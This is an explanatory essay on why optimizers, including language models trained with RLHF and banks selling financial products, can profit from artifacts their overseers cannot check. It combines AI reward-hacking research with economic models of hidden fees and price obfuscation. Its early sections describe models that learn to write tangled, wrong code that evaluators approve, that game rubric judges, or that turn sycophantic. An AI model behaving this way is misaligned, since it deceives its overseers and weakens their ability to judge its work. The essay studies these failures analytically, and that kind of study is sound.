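# When optimizers profit from producing artifacts their overseers cannot understand

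## What does it mean to profit from being hard to understand?

An optimizer is a process or agent that adjusts what it produces in order to raise a score or a profit. A language model in training and a bank that designs investments for households are both optimizers. Each produces artifacts, such as programs, proofs, arguments, contracts or financial products, and an overseer judges them and thereby determines the optimizer's reward. If bad work gets past the overseer more easily when it is complicated, the optimizer may earn more from complicated work than from clear work. AI safety researchers study this possibility because developers train language models partly on the approval of people who check the models' output, which is getting harder to check.

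*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) gives an example from an experiment on how RLHF affects what people approve. A language model wrote a program for the same problem before and after the training, and both programs were wrong. The earlier program was clearly structured, and the evaluators (people hired to judge model outputs) could see by reading it that it failed to handle one condition. The later program had tangled branching logic that the evaluators struggled to follow, so they wrote three tests, saw it pass all three, and approved it. On the full set of tests that came with the problem, the program they approved passed 32.6%, while the one whose error they had caught passed 58.1%.

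Legibility here means how well a given reader, in a given time, can tell whether an artifact is sound. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses the word more loosely. It grades a model's written reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether a person can follow it, so confused or mistaken reasoning can still score well. In the stricter sense, a fluent argument that keeps its reader from noticing an error has poor legibility. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) formalizes the stricter sense as checkability. The checker must accept the correct solutions that a helpful producer supplies, and no producer of the same class may be able to get an incorrect solution accepted. Neither people nor neural networks meet that standard perfectly, so in practice the paper uses approximations of both conditions.

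Both definitions name a reader, and the same artifact can be legible to one reader but not to another. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Several independent checking programs had accepted it, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The proof is about as legible to a proof checker as an artifact can be, but mathematicians can barely read it, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

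### From human judgment to a training score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that made human approval a standard part of language model training. The textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps:

1. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions.
2. People judge the model's outputs, usually by saying which of two they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments.
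3. The language model produces many outputs, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely.

People are no longer involved after step 2, because paying someone to read every output in step 3 would cost too much. That leaves three quantities, which Wen and colleagues distinguish. True quality is what the developer wants, such as a program that works, and establishing it can take several experts with no time limit. The evaluator's belief is one person's verdict after a few minutes. The proxy reward is the score used in training, and it only approximates the evaluator's verdict, which only approximates true quality. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy".

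Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward without a rise in true quality. Formal definitions ask for more than that. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) credits the first one to Skalse and colleagues in 2022, who called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Write $J(\pi)$ for the true reward that a policy $\pi$ (a way of behaving) earns on average, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The proxy is then unhackable if, for every pair of policies,

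$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \implies J(\pi') \ge J(\pi).$$

Few practical proxies could pass such a test, since it covers every pair of policies, however strange. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore starts from a baseline of ordinary behavior. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under that baseline, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy pushes the true reward below what the baseline earned. In a traffic simulator, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes when people drove normally, but self-driving cars optimized for average speed left commuters worse off than typical human driving did.

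Both formal definitions require true quality to fall. The looser definition is more useful for hard-to-check work. If a model's programs are wrong as often as before but reviewers catch fewer of the errors, more bad programs pass review even though true quality has not changed.

How strongly training optimizes the reward also matters. Lambert writes that in a typical run, the reward model's score keeps climbing while actual quality peaks and then declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this effect by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans, which made it practical to track both scores. The effect is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

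Some reward hacking is easy to spot. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly, and anyone who reads such an output can reject it. Weaknesses that the reward model shares with human evaluators are more worrying. Evaluators in a hurry take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and a reward model trained on their verdicts inherits those tendencies. Wen and colleagues argue that exploiting human weaknesses is harder for a model than exploiting the reward model, since the model never observes human verdicts directly during training. It is also more harmful, because people cannot reject what they do not recognize as bad. OpenAI ran into something like this in 2025, when one of its models became sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily. According to the RLHF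 Book, the benchmarks looked good and testers who compared versions preferred the sycophantic one, although expert testers said that it "felt off".

RLHF is a smaller part of training than it was in 2022. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from the original three steps to large-scale training on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a math answer is right, and then to recipes that train many specialist models and merge them into one. Many newer teams also use [another AI model's judgments] instead of human ratings. The weakness remains wherever the score still comes from an imperfect judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it in training on both human and AI feedback. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes it in training on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that an AI judge applies. Models learn to meet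 the listed criteria while the answer as a whole gets worse.

### Three reasons why work can be hard to check

Some artifacts are hard to check because the problem itself is hard, so that any honest solution would be difficult to judge. We can call this inherent complexity. In 2026 OpenAI submitted for expert review a machine-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but the physicists who reviewed it had to establish that the theorem proved was the theorem announced (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak, and the reviewers had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. The difficulty came from the subject. For a machine-checked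 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community settled the same question in about a day, because experts had long since written and vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis.

Work can also be hard to check because nothing rewards clarity. Being clear takes effort, and an optimizer that earns the same reward without it has no incentive to make that effort. The Riemann proof looks like an example. Alpöge said that he could not have produced anything readable anyway and that he would bet most of the material is unnecessary. The checkers would have rejected a flawed proof, so it contains no hidden flaw, but they do not penalize length. Kirchner and colleagues found the same tendency in a model rewarded only for correct answers to grade-school math problems, which wrote solutions that people found difficult to evaluate.

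The optimizer profits from being hard to understand only in the remaining case, where complexity hides flaws and so earns reward. This complexity is deliberate in the sense that it is there because it benefits the producer, not because the task needs it. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and gets 60 wrong. If reviewers pass 18 of the wrong programs when the code is clear and 30 when it is tangled, then tangled code earns 12 extra approvals, provided that the reviewers still approve the 40 correct programs.

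Training can push a model toward tangled code even if neither the model nor its developers intend to deceive anyone. During training, the model produces some clear programs and some tangled ones, more or less at random. Clear programs that are wrong fail review and earn no reward, but some of the tangled wrong ones pass and are rewarded as if they were correct. The algorithm makes whatever was rewarded more likely next time, so with enough repetition the model shifts toward tangled code. Wen and colleagues designed their experiment to study this unintended effect, using ordinary training data, prompts and rewards, and never asking the model to mislead.

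### Telling the three apart

A tangled program looks the same however it came about, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. One useful comparison is with a simpler artifact that does the same job, because its existence shows that the extra complexity was not inherent. Landymore estimates that the AI's Riemann proof would take about 60,000 pages if written out as a paper, and mentions another mathematician's handwritten solution of under 1,000 pages. If the shorter solution holds up, most of the AI proof's length was not needed to solve the problem.

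The existence of a simpler alternative does not show whether complexity is deliberate or comes from neglecting clarity. Researchers can test this by keeping the tasks fixed and changing the reward. Wen and colleagues trained their models again, this time rewarding actual correctness, so convincing but wrong outputs received no reward. This should remove any reward for hiding flaws behind complexity, but neglect should continue, because rewarding correctness does not reward clarity either. The false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as right) rose much less than it had under the proxy reward. On a reading-comprehension task, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. Their uncertainty seems to point to neglected clarity, since complexity that training had selected for getting past readers would leave them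 confident and wrong.

An artifact's complexity is weak evidence about its quality, because complexity can benefit the producer even when it hides no flaw. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) presents an economic model in which a seller chooses both a product's quality and how difficult it is to evaluate, and the buyer can learn about quality only imperfectly. A seller may make a good product more complex when the buyer already intends to accept it, so that the buyer does not examine it and reject it by mistake. If the product is bad and the buyer would otherwise refuse it, the seller may simplify it in the hope that the buyer will mistakenly accept it.

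### Complex, secret and opaque

When complexity is deliberate, the overseer has the entire artifact and still cannot judge it. This differs from secrecy, where a seller conceals a fee or a developer withholds source code, and disclosure would fix the problem. It also differs from the opacity of AI models, whose internal computations are hard even for their developers to interpret. Kirchner and colleagues call the effort to account for a model's own reasoning explainability, and point out that explainability and legibility can each occur without the other. For example, one can verify a proof without knowing how its author found it.

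One example is Jayanne 4, an investment that the French bank Crédit Agricole sold to households in 2007, collecting more than 2 billion euros. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) reproduces its payoff formula. The product credited 5% a year for three years. For each of the next five years, it credited 5% only if none of four stock indices was below its starting level. After eight years, investors got their money back plus either the sum of those yearly credits or the basket's average performance at six-monthly readings, capped at 100%, whichever was larger. This description is complete, but few buyers could have used it to work out what the product was worth. It returned 116% of the original investment, or 1.8% a year.

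Products like this make finance a natural place to look for evidence. Banks can design payoff formulas almost freely, so the complexity is largely their choice, and the formulas are written down, so researchers can count their features and conditions. Researchers can also estimate what the producer gains from the markup, the gap between a product's selling price and its estimated fair value. AI research usually lacks such a measure. Theory gives reasons to expect a gain. Carlin (2009), in *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, models firms that complicate their prices, which keeps some customers uninformed and gives the firms more market power. But the three explanations compete in finance too. An older view holds that complex products spread risk better and fit what investors want, which would make much of the complexity inherent. In an earlier version of their study,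 *What Drives Financial Complexity*, Célérier and Vallée (2013) described complexity as "a by-product" of banks catering to investors who want high returns, so complexity may accompany what sells the product without itself helping to sell it. *Price complexity in laboratory markets* (2024), from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, notes that products with additional fees typically have additional features too, so a direct comparison of simple and complex products cannot show which of the two affected buyers.

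## When does complexity pay, in theory?

As work becomes more complex, an overseer catches fewer of the flawed pieces, which helps the producer, but also rejects more of the sound ones, which hurts the producer. Complexity benefits the producer only when the first effect is larger.

### A model of approval

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that a share $q$ of a producer's outputs is flawed, that the overseer catches flaws at rate $d$, and that she wrongly rejects sound work at rate $r$. The share of outputs she approves is then

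$$A = q(1-d) + (1-q)(1-r).$$

Suppose a producer gets 40% of its outputs wrong. When its work is simple, the overseer catches 70% of the flawed outputs and rejects 5% of the sound ones, so she approves 69% of all outputs. When its work is complex, she catches only 30% of the flawed outputs and rejects 10% of the sound ones, so she approves 82%. The producer's approval rate rises by 13 percentage points even though its work is no more accurate. The overseer does worse, because flawed outputs now make up 34% of what she approves instead of 17%.

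Writing $s$ for simple and $c$ for complex, complexity pays when

$$q\,(d_s - d_c) > (1-q)\,(r_c - r_s).$$

The left side is the extra flawed work that the overseer approves, and the right side is the extra sound work that she rejects. Which side is larger depends heavily on the producer's error rate. If only 5% of outputs are flawed and the overseer's rates stay the same, she approves 92% of simple work and 89% of complex work. A producer that is nearly always right has few flawed outputs that complexity could get approved, so it loses more from mistaken rejections. With these rates, complexity increases approvals only when the error rate is above about 11%.

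How the overseer treats work she cannot follow matters just as much. If she rejects half of the sound complex work from the producer that errs 40% of the time, instead of a tenth, approval of its complex work falls to 58%, well below the 69% for its simple work. (Rejecting about a third would be enough to remove the gain.) An overseer this suspicious would probably catch more flawed work too, which would lower approval further. But if the producer has no simpler version to offer, she discards half of its sound work and gets nothing clearer in return.

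Helping the overseer can strengthen the incentive to produce complex work. Suppose training teaches her to catch 90% of the flaws in simple work but no more of the flaws in complex work than before. Approval of simple work drops to 61% while approval of complex work stays at 82%, so the reward for complexity rises from 13 percentage points to 21. The incentive depends on the gap between the two detection rates, so better checking weakens the incentive only if it narrows that gap.

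The model treats the error rate and the overseer's habits as fixed. But a producer may choose how much effort to put into quality, and an overseer may draw conclusions from how hard something is to read. Economists have studied both possibilities, with a buyer in place of the overseer and a purchase in place of approval.

### Why obscurity should backfire

According to a well-known argument, hiding information should not pay at all. Imagine four sellers whose products are worth $40, $30, $20 and $10, and a buyer who cannot tell them apart unless the sellers explain what they are offering. If nobody explains, she will pay the average, $25. The sellers of the $40 and $30 products can do better by explaining, so they do. The buyer then knows that a silent seller's product is worth $20 or $10, so she will pay only $15. The seller of the $20 product now does better by explaining too, and the buyer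 can infer that the one seller still silent has the $10 product. Economists call this unravelling.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. In *A search cost model of obfuscation*, Ellison and Wolitzky (2012) remark that anyone who has shopped for a mattress or tried to compare banks' fees will find the argument easy to doubt.

Asriyan and colleagues prove a similar result for complexity. In their benchmark case, the buyer learns a product's quality perfectly if the seller simplifies it, and gets only an unreliable impression if he doesn't. The seller of a good product simplifies it, because an unreliable impression could only lose him the sale. The buyer therefore infers that any complex product is bad and refuses it. Bad products stop selling, so only good, simple ones get made. In terms of the approval model, the overseer rejects all complex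 work, and the producer has no reason to supply any.

The argument rests on several assumptions. The buyer has to notice that information is missing and treat its absence as bad news. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) cites experimental evidence that people often fail to do so. The seller has to be able to explain the product at little cost, and the buyer has to be able to trust and understand the explanation. The argument therefore doesn't apply to inherently complex products, including contracts whose value would take too much computation to check. If some good products can't be made clear, buyers can no longer conclude that an unclear product is a bad one.

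### Fees that buyers overlook

Gabaix and Laibson drop the assumption that every buyer notices what is missing. Their example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. A guest who does not plan ahead also spends $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. An attentive guest can avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi, but the inconvenience is equivalent to a $10 cost. Hotels compete fiercely, so each just covers its costs.

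A hotel has two sensible ways to price the extras. It can charge $20 and collect from inattentive guests only, or it can charge $10, the most that attentive guests will pay before they start avoiding the extras, and collect from everyone. If $\alpha$ is the share of inattentive guests, hiding a high price brings in $20\alpha$ per guest on average and the lower price brings in $10. Hiding it is better when more than half the guests are inattentive. More generally, if $\bar p$ is the highest price a firm can charge for the extra and $e$ is the cost of avoiding it, the model has an equilibrium (a situation in which no firm gains by changing its behavior alone) with hidden prices when

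$$\alpha > \frac{e}{\bar p}.$$

Competition forces the hotels to use this money to cut the price of the room, which guests do compare. If three quarters of guests are inattentive, extras bring in $15 per guest on average and the room sells for $85. Inattentive guests end up paying $105. They subsidize the attentive guests, who pay $85 and put up with $10 worth of inconvenience, a total of $95, which is less than the room costs to provide.

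A rival may gain nothing by exposing these hidden prices. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that firms would advertise a lower total cost and win customers from competitors with expensive extras. But Gabaix and Laibson imagine a hotel chain called Transparent that charges $100 for the room, gives the extras away and warns everyone about Hilton's prices. A guest who hears the warning stays at Hilton anyway, because she learns that she can book a room there for $85, avoid the extras, and come out $5 ahead of Transparent's price. The campaign reduces Hilton's revenue but gains Transparent nothing, even if the advertising is free. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", because no firm can make money on a customer once she has been educated. A mutual fund company faces a similar problem if it explains that picking stocks rarely works, because the customer will then want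 an index fund, on which the company earns very little.

The curse requires enough inattentive buyers. If only 40% of guests were inattentive, hidden extras would bring in $8 per guest and the room would cost $92. A stay would then cost an attentive guest $102, including the inconvenience, so Transparent could win her over. In the equilibrium without hiding, hotels charge $90 for the room and $10 for the extras, and everybody pays $100.

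Learning also makes hidden prices harder to sustain. If guests make eight visits and overpay on the first six before they catch on, the share of inattentive guests needed to sustain hidden prices rises from one half to two thirds. Gabaix and Laibson expect any particular hidden fee to fade for this reason. But they suggest the practice of hiding fees might survive because new customers arrive who have not learned yet, people forget, and firms invent new fees.

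Although hidden extras differ from an artifact that an overseer has in full but cannot judge, the model explains why suspicion may fail as a defense. An inattentive buyer does not mark down a product for extras she cannot see, because she does not know to look for them. Similarly, an evaluator who follows most of a program would not mark it down for containing a case she never realized she should test.

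### Prices that buyers cannot compare

In Carlin's model, buyers know that they are confused. All the firms sell the same product, and each chooses a price and how complicated to make it. *A More General Model of Price Complexity* (Chioveanu, 2019) simplifies the mechanism to two levels of complexity. Some buyers are experts who understand every price and buy the cheapest, while the others are confused and pick a firm at random. Each firm that makes its price more complicated increases the share of confused buyers.

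Suppose there are five firms and 40% of buyers are confused. Every firm gets 8% of the market whatever it charges (up to the most that buyers will pay), and the cheapest firm also gets the remaining 60%, who are experts. A firm with a high price has no hope of attracting the experts, so it makes its price complicated to confuse as many buyers as possible, while a firm with a low price keeps it simple because it wants more experts. Firms cannot all settle on simple prices, because competition would then drive profits to zero, and any one of them could earn something by confusing a few buyers. Instead, they vary both price and complexity unpredictably, with high prices and high complexity going together.

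Carlin finds that firms respond to added competition by making their prices more complex, and that prices may even rise. With more firms in the market, each is less likely to be the cheapest, so profiting from confused buyers becomes more attractive.

Chioveanu shows that the effect on profits is less certain than the effect on complexity. Carlin assumes that each complicated price adds the same amount of confusion. But buyers might get used to jargon, so that each further complicated price confuses fewer additional people, or get worn down by it, so that each one confuses more. Suppose one of ten firms with complicated prices switches to a simple price. Under Carlin's assumption, the share of confused buyers falls by a tenth. If each complicated price confuses twice as many additional people as the one before, the share falls by half. If each confuses half as many, it falls by only about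 a tenth of one percent. In very large markets, nearly every firm uses complicated prices in all of these cases. But when each complicated price confuses more additional people than the one before, profits fall toward zero, because one firm's switch to a simple price ends the confusion of so many buyers. Widespread complexity therefore does not prove that sellers profit from it.

Another important assumption is that confused buyers choose at random. As Ellison and Wolitzky point out, buyers in Carlin's model see roughly how complex the market is before they decide whether to study it, but not how complex each firm's price is, so they cannot punish a firm for complexity. Edwards (2018), in *Pricing and obfuscation with complexity averse consumers*, lets some of them do so. In a market with two firms, a share $\delta$ of the confused buyers choose the simpler offer, and the rest choose at random.

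Suppose that 90% of buyers understand the prices when both firms keep them simple, 70% when one firm does, and 50% when neither does. If confused buyers choose at random, Edwards's formula implies that each firm keeps its price simple half the time. If a third of confused buyers favor the simpler offer, the figure rises to three quarters. Once two thirds do, both firms always choose simple prices. As in the approval model, suspicion discourages complexity, but here not every buyer has to penalize it. A large enough minority who favor simpler offers can reduce complexity for everyone. *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods* (Gaudeul and Sugden, 2009) proposes a related counterforce, that buyers consider only the offers that are easiest to compare.

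Buyers who favor simple offers do not always get a good deal themselves. In a second version of Edwards's model, firms choose how complicated to make their offers before they set prices, and the simpler offer can then cost more. These buyers' preference for simplicity still lowers what other buyers pay.

Edwards's model also confirms that better-informed buyers do not necessarily lead to simpler prices. In the earlier case where confused buyers choose at random, 90% of buyers understand the prices when both are simple, and firms choose simple prices 50% of the time. If a financial education program raises that 90% to 100%, firms choose simple prices only 40% of the time, because simple prices now expose them to sharper price competition and are less profitable. Chioveanu finds that greater buyer sophistication lowers prices in a two-firm market but does not change how often firms choose complicated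 prices. In *The Tragedy of Complexity* (2019), buyers divide their attention among many products, and giving them more capacity to process information can make products more likely to be too complex. This risk is greatest for products that buyers already understand fairly well.

### Making it costly to look elsewhere

Ellison and Wolitzky conclude that obscurity can be profitable even if every buyer is rational and understands each price once she has found it, provided that finding it takes time. A shop can make its price slower to find by adding web pages to click through, telling its staff to talk for longer, or using a complicated fee schedule. Buyers cannot tell how long a shop will take until they have visited it. Some buyers learn every price without effort, while the rest must spend time on each search.

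Shops as a group benefit when searching is slow, because buyers who search less pay more. The benefit to any one shop is less obvious. By the time a buyer discovers that a shop is slow, she has already spent the time, and the delay doesn't stop her from visiting the next one. Ellison and Wolitzky add the realistic assumption that each further hour of shopping is slightly more unpleasant than the last. A slow visit to one shop then makes her less willing to visit the next.

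Suppose a buyer has found a price of $100, and visiting another shop would take $12 worth of effort, exactly what she expects to save by going. A shop that charges $101 would lose her. But if it also wastes enough of her time that the next visit would take $13 worth of effort, she will pay the extra dollar and go home. Any shop can do this starting from the highest price in the market, so that price climbs until it reaches what a monopolist would charge. This happens even if shopping becomes only very slightly more unpleasant with time, because each shop needs to go only a little further than the others.

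In this model, technology that makes searching easier may not help buyers, because shops can offset it by wasting more of buyers' time. In the simplest version, a small reduction in unavoidable search time does not change prices. As in Carlin's model, competition causes the obscurity. A monopolist would not obscure its prices, since it has no rivals to keep buyers away from.

In another version of the model, each extra hour of shopping is no worse than the one before, but buyers do not know how long it normally takes to get a price. Someone who spends an afternoon getting a quote from one building contractor may conclude that every contractor is as slow and accept the quote. The slow seller gains because buyers assume other sellers are slow too. An overseer could make the same mistake with a tangled piece of work if she assumed that the task itself made it hard to understand.

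### Good products can be complex too

The buyer in Asriyan and colleagues' main model faces that uncertainty about every product. She can see how complex it is, but not how much of the complexity is original and how much the seller added. She examines the product and forms an impression of its quality, and the more complex the product is, the more often that impression is wrong. At the greatest complexity, her impression is no more accurate than a coin toss. Unlike in the benchmark case, simplifying the product does not guarantee that she learns its true quality.

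How a buyer reacts to complexity depends on what she believed beforehand. Suppose she will buy anything at least 50% likely to be good and starts out 80% sure that the product is. If impressions of the product are wrong more than 20% of the time, she will buy even after a bad impression. If the seller of a good product keeps it simple and impressions are wrong 10% of the time, he loses one sale in ten. If he makes it complex enough that she ignores her impression, he loses none. When the buyer starts out only 20% sure, a seller does better with a simple product, because she refuses anything too complex to judge reliably.

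In the model, good products are simple and bad ones complex only when the buyer is neither very trusting nor very suspicious. Complexity is then a warning sign, as in the unravelling argument. The reverse pattern never occurs, because the seller of a bad product always has a stronger incentive to make it complex than the seller of a good one.

Sellers earn more from a bad product than from a good one if the buyer accepts it. When she is very trusting, almost everything sells, so sellers prefer to make bad products, but when she is very suspicious, bad products sell too rarely to be worth making. The market settles at a mixture in which the share of bad products matches the share she expects. The approval model took the producer's error rate as given, but here easy approval raises it.

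Because of this feedback, whether more complex products are better or worse depends on what has changed in the market. If buyers want the product more, perhaps because their alternatives have become worse, they become less strict, and products get both worse and more complex. If sellers' interests move close enough to buyers', products get both better and more complex, because buyers trust them more and sellers use complexity to keep buyers from rejecting them by mistake. Adding a few honest sellers to the market changes nothing on average, because the other sellers respond by making more bad products. They can no longer do this once there are so many honest sellers that the others make only bad products.

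Competition reduces complexity in Asriyan and colleagues' model but increases it in Carlin's and in Ellison and Wolitzky's. The models differ in how complexity affects the buyer's alternatives. Asriyan and colleagues assume that it affects only her impression of the product in front of her, so she can still turn to rivals as easily as before. When other sellers are easy to find, she can be stricter about what she accepts, and sellers respond with better and simpler products. In the other two models, one seller's complexity makes it harder for her to find or recognize a better offer elsewhere, and sellers need that protection most when they have many rivals. In the CFPB's laboratory markets, more competition generally reduced the harm from complex prices but did not eliminate it.

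## What do hidden fees show about buyers and sellers?

The most convincing studies of whether sellers profit from hiding a charge compare sales of the same kind of product when the charge is easy to see and when it is not. Ordinary sales records are a poor test because sellers who hide charges usually differ in other ways from sellers who display them. Researchers have deliberately varied how visible a charge is in online auctions, and in India a rule change altered the visibility of a charge.

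### Moving the price into the shipping charge

The winner of an online auction pays the winning bid plus shipping. Suppose several bidders each think a video game is worth $20 delivered. Attentive bidders will bid up to $20 if shipping is free and up to $16 if it costs $4, so the seller collects $20 either way. Bidders who ignore shipping will bid up to $20 in both cases, so a seller who charges $4 for it collects $24.

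In *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions, half for music CDs and half for Xbox games. They fixed the lowest total that a winner could pay and varied how it was split between the opening bid and the shipping charge. Under a standard theorem in auction theory, the split should not affect revenue. In one version, which Newswise's *Maximizing Sales on eBay* describes, the minimum total was $4, and the auction opened at one cent with $3.99 for shipping. In another, most of the $4 was in the opening bid. The results suggested that bidders gave less attention to shipping costs than to the price, or overlooked them completely.

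A low opening bid could raise revenue for other reasons, though. It might attract more bidders, or people might keep separate mental budgets for an item and its delivery. *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression* (Brown, Hossain and Morgan, 2010) therefore varied both the size and the visibility of the shipping charge. When sellers hid the charge, raising it increased their revenue, and changes in the number of bidders did not explain the gain. An earlier version of the paper reports that the way the price was split no longer mattered once bidders could see each part. If separate mental budgets had caused the gain, the split would presumably still have mattered, since bidders still faced two prices.

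Brown and colleagues found that a seller with a low shipping charge earned more by disclosing it. Bidders who cannot see the charge may assume a typical one, so a seller who asks for less gains by saying so. This is how unravelling starts, but it was evidently incomplete, because raising a hidden charge still paid. When eBay began to display shipping fees prominently, sellers no longer gained by moving money into shipping, yet their average revenue seems to have gone up, so hiding a charge can apparently benefit one seller without benefiting sellers as a group.

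Buyers are also far from oblivious to shipping fees. *Do bidders compensate for shipping fees in online auctions?* examined 530 eBay auctions of computer monitors and 242 of 1921 silver dollars. Higher shipping fees went with much lower winning bids for the monitors but made no difference for the coins. Sellers set their own fees, so this is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people check a charge when they expect it to be large. Across more than six thousand items on eBay, prices fell by less than shipping fees rose, although switching from a small fee to free shipping raised the expected price by more than $2.

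### A fee taken a little each day

Anagol and Kim (2010), in *The Impact of Shrouded Fees*, studied Indian mutual funds, where much more money was at stake. An open-end fund keeps accepting new money, while a closed-end fund stops after an initial offer period. Both could charge new investors up to 6%, either as an entry load or as "initial issue expenses". The fund company deducts an entry load at once, so someone who invests 100 rupees sees only 94 on the first statement. It deducts initial issue expenses from the fund's assets in daily installments. Over three years, the same 6 rupees comes to 0.0055 rupees a day, which an investor could hardly distinguish from ordinary market movements. Advertisements for closed-end funds typically promised a zero entry load, while the issue expenses appeared in the later pages of the offer document.

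The regulator changed the rules twice, first in April 2006 and again in January 2008.

| Period | Funds that could collect the charge gradually | New closed-end funds |
|---|---|---|
| 66 months before April 2006 | Both kinds | 2 |
| April 2006 to January 2008 (22 months) | Closed-end only | 45 |
| 20 months after January 2008 | Neither kind | 0 |

The 45 closed-end funds raised $7.6 billion. Those that estimated their issue expenses gave an average of 5.84%, while open-end funds charged an average entry load of 1.75%. Anagol and Kim put the cost to investors at about $500 million. That looks too high, because the 4.25 percentage point gap they use would come to about $320 million on $7.6 billion. Even $320 million may be slightly too high, since about half of the closed-end funds stated only that they would charge up to 6%.

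The strongest evidence is that companies stopped launching closed-end funds after January 2008, even though the rules still allowed these funds to charge 6% openly. If investors had valued something about the funds enough to pay 6% for it, companies could have gone on selling them. Indian share prices fell sharply in 2008, which might have ended the boom anyway, but in 2009 open-end equity funds still took in about $100 million a month while closed-end equity funds took in nothing.

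Investors did not get better returns for the higher fees either. Before entry loads and issue expenses, and after adjusting for risk, closed-end funds earned 0.76 to 0.89 percentage points a month less than open-end funds. Perhaps investors simply liked to pay later. But to prefer 6 rupees spread over three years to 2.25 rupees now (the entry load that most open-end funds charged), they would have had to discount the future at about 125% a year. (Anagol and Kim give 224%, but their formula yields a yearly growth factor of about 2.24, which is a rate of about 125%.)

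Brokers' salesmanship probably explains part of the boom. Brokers brought in about 72% of the money that flowed into Indian mutual funds, and many people in the industry believed that they steered clients to high-fee funds because those fees paid their commissions. But salesmanship does not easily explain why the boom ended, because a 6% entry load could have paid for the same commissions. Brokers seem to have succeeded in selling high-fee funds only while clients did not see the fee.

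### Do expensive funds write harder documents?

An Indian investor who found the issue expenses could have understood them with little trouble. *Obfuscation in Mutual Funds* (deHaan, Song and colleagues, 2020) examines whether funds with high fees also produce documents that are harder to understand. It studies American funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. These funds hold nearly the same shares and earn nearly the same returns before fees, so there is little inherent complexity to explain.

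The fees nonetheless differ widely. In 2019, the brokerage firm Schwab charged 0.02% a year for its S&P 500 fund. Deutsche's fund came in five versions, called share classes, and the most expensive cost 5.06% over one year, including sales charges. Before expenses, the two funds returned 31.46% and 31.47%. Schwab described its fund's objective in 14 words, while Deutsche used 60.

deHaan and colleagues collected data on 38 funds from 1994 to 2017 to see whether the pattern was general. They measured how hard each fund's prospectus was to read by its length, the length of its sentences, how many other funds it covered, and how much of the summary repeated sentences from the main text. They measured how complicated the fees were by counting share classes and the types and tiers of charges.

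Across whole prospectuses, more expensive funds repeated more text and shared their prospectus with more other funds, but neither overall length nor sentence length had a clear relationship with fees. The relationship was stronger in the short summary of expenses, where an investor would look for the fee. There, funds that scored one standard deviation higher on a measure of difficulty charged 0.28 to 0.45 percentage points more. For complicated fee structures, the difference was 0.35 to 0.52 points. These differences are large because most of the funds charged between 0.2% and 1.15%.

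A fund with complicated fees needs more words to explain them, so some of the difficult writing might be unavoidable. deHaan and colleagues therefore examined passages unrelated to fees. Expensive funds had longer statements of their objective, even though all the funds had the same one. For 25 funds, they also compared each fund's summary of the risk that share prices will fall with its full description. The expensive funds' summaries condensed this generic warning less and were more likely to copy it word for word.

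These findings are correlations, because nobody assigned difficult prospectuses to some funds and clear ones to others. The study also does not measure how many investors a fund gains by having a difficult prospectus. deHaan and colleagues base their predictions on Carlin's model, in which a firm chooses its price and its complexity together, and the data match that prediction. They don't argue that complexity causes high fees.

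### Might the higher fees buy something?

Expensive funds may offer better service, such as advice or a helpful call center, which a comparison of returns would miss. If so, their customers are not making a mistake. deHaan and colleagues tested this by subtracting marketing fees, which include payments for customer service, from total fees. The remaining fees were still higher at funds with more complex documents. The companies behind expensive funds also ran fewer index funds than the companies behind cheap ones and offered a similar range of other products, such as bank accounts and insurance.

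Most customers of an expensive fund would have saved more by switching to a cheap fund than by choosing carefully among the expensive fund's share classes. The cheapest class of an expensive fund cost 0.56% a year on average, while the most expensive class of a cheap fund cost 0.16%. This weakens another defense companies give for multiple share classes, that they suit different customers because one class may be cheaper for someone who sells soon and another for someone who holds for years.

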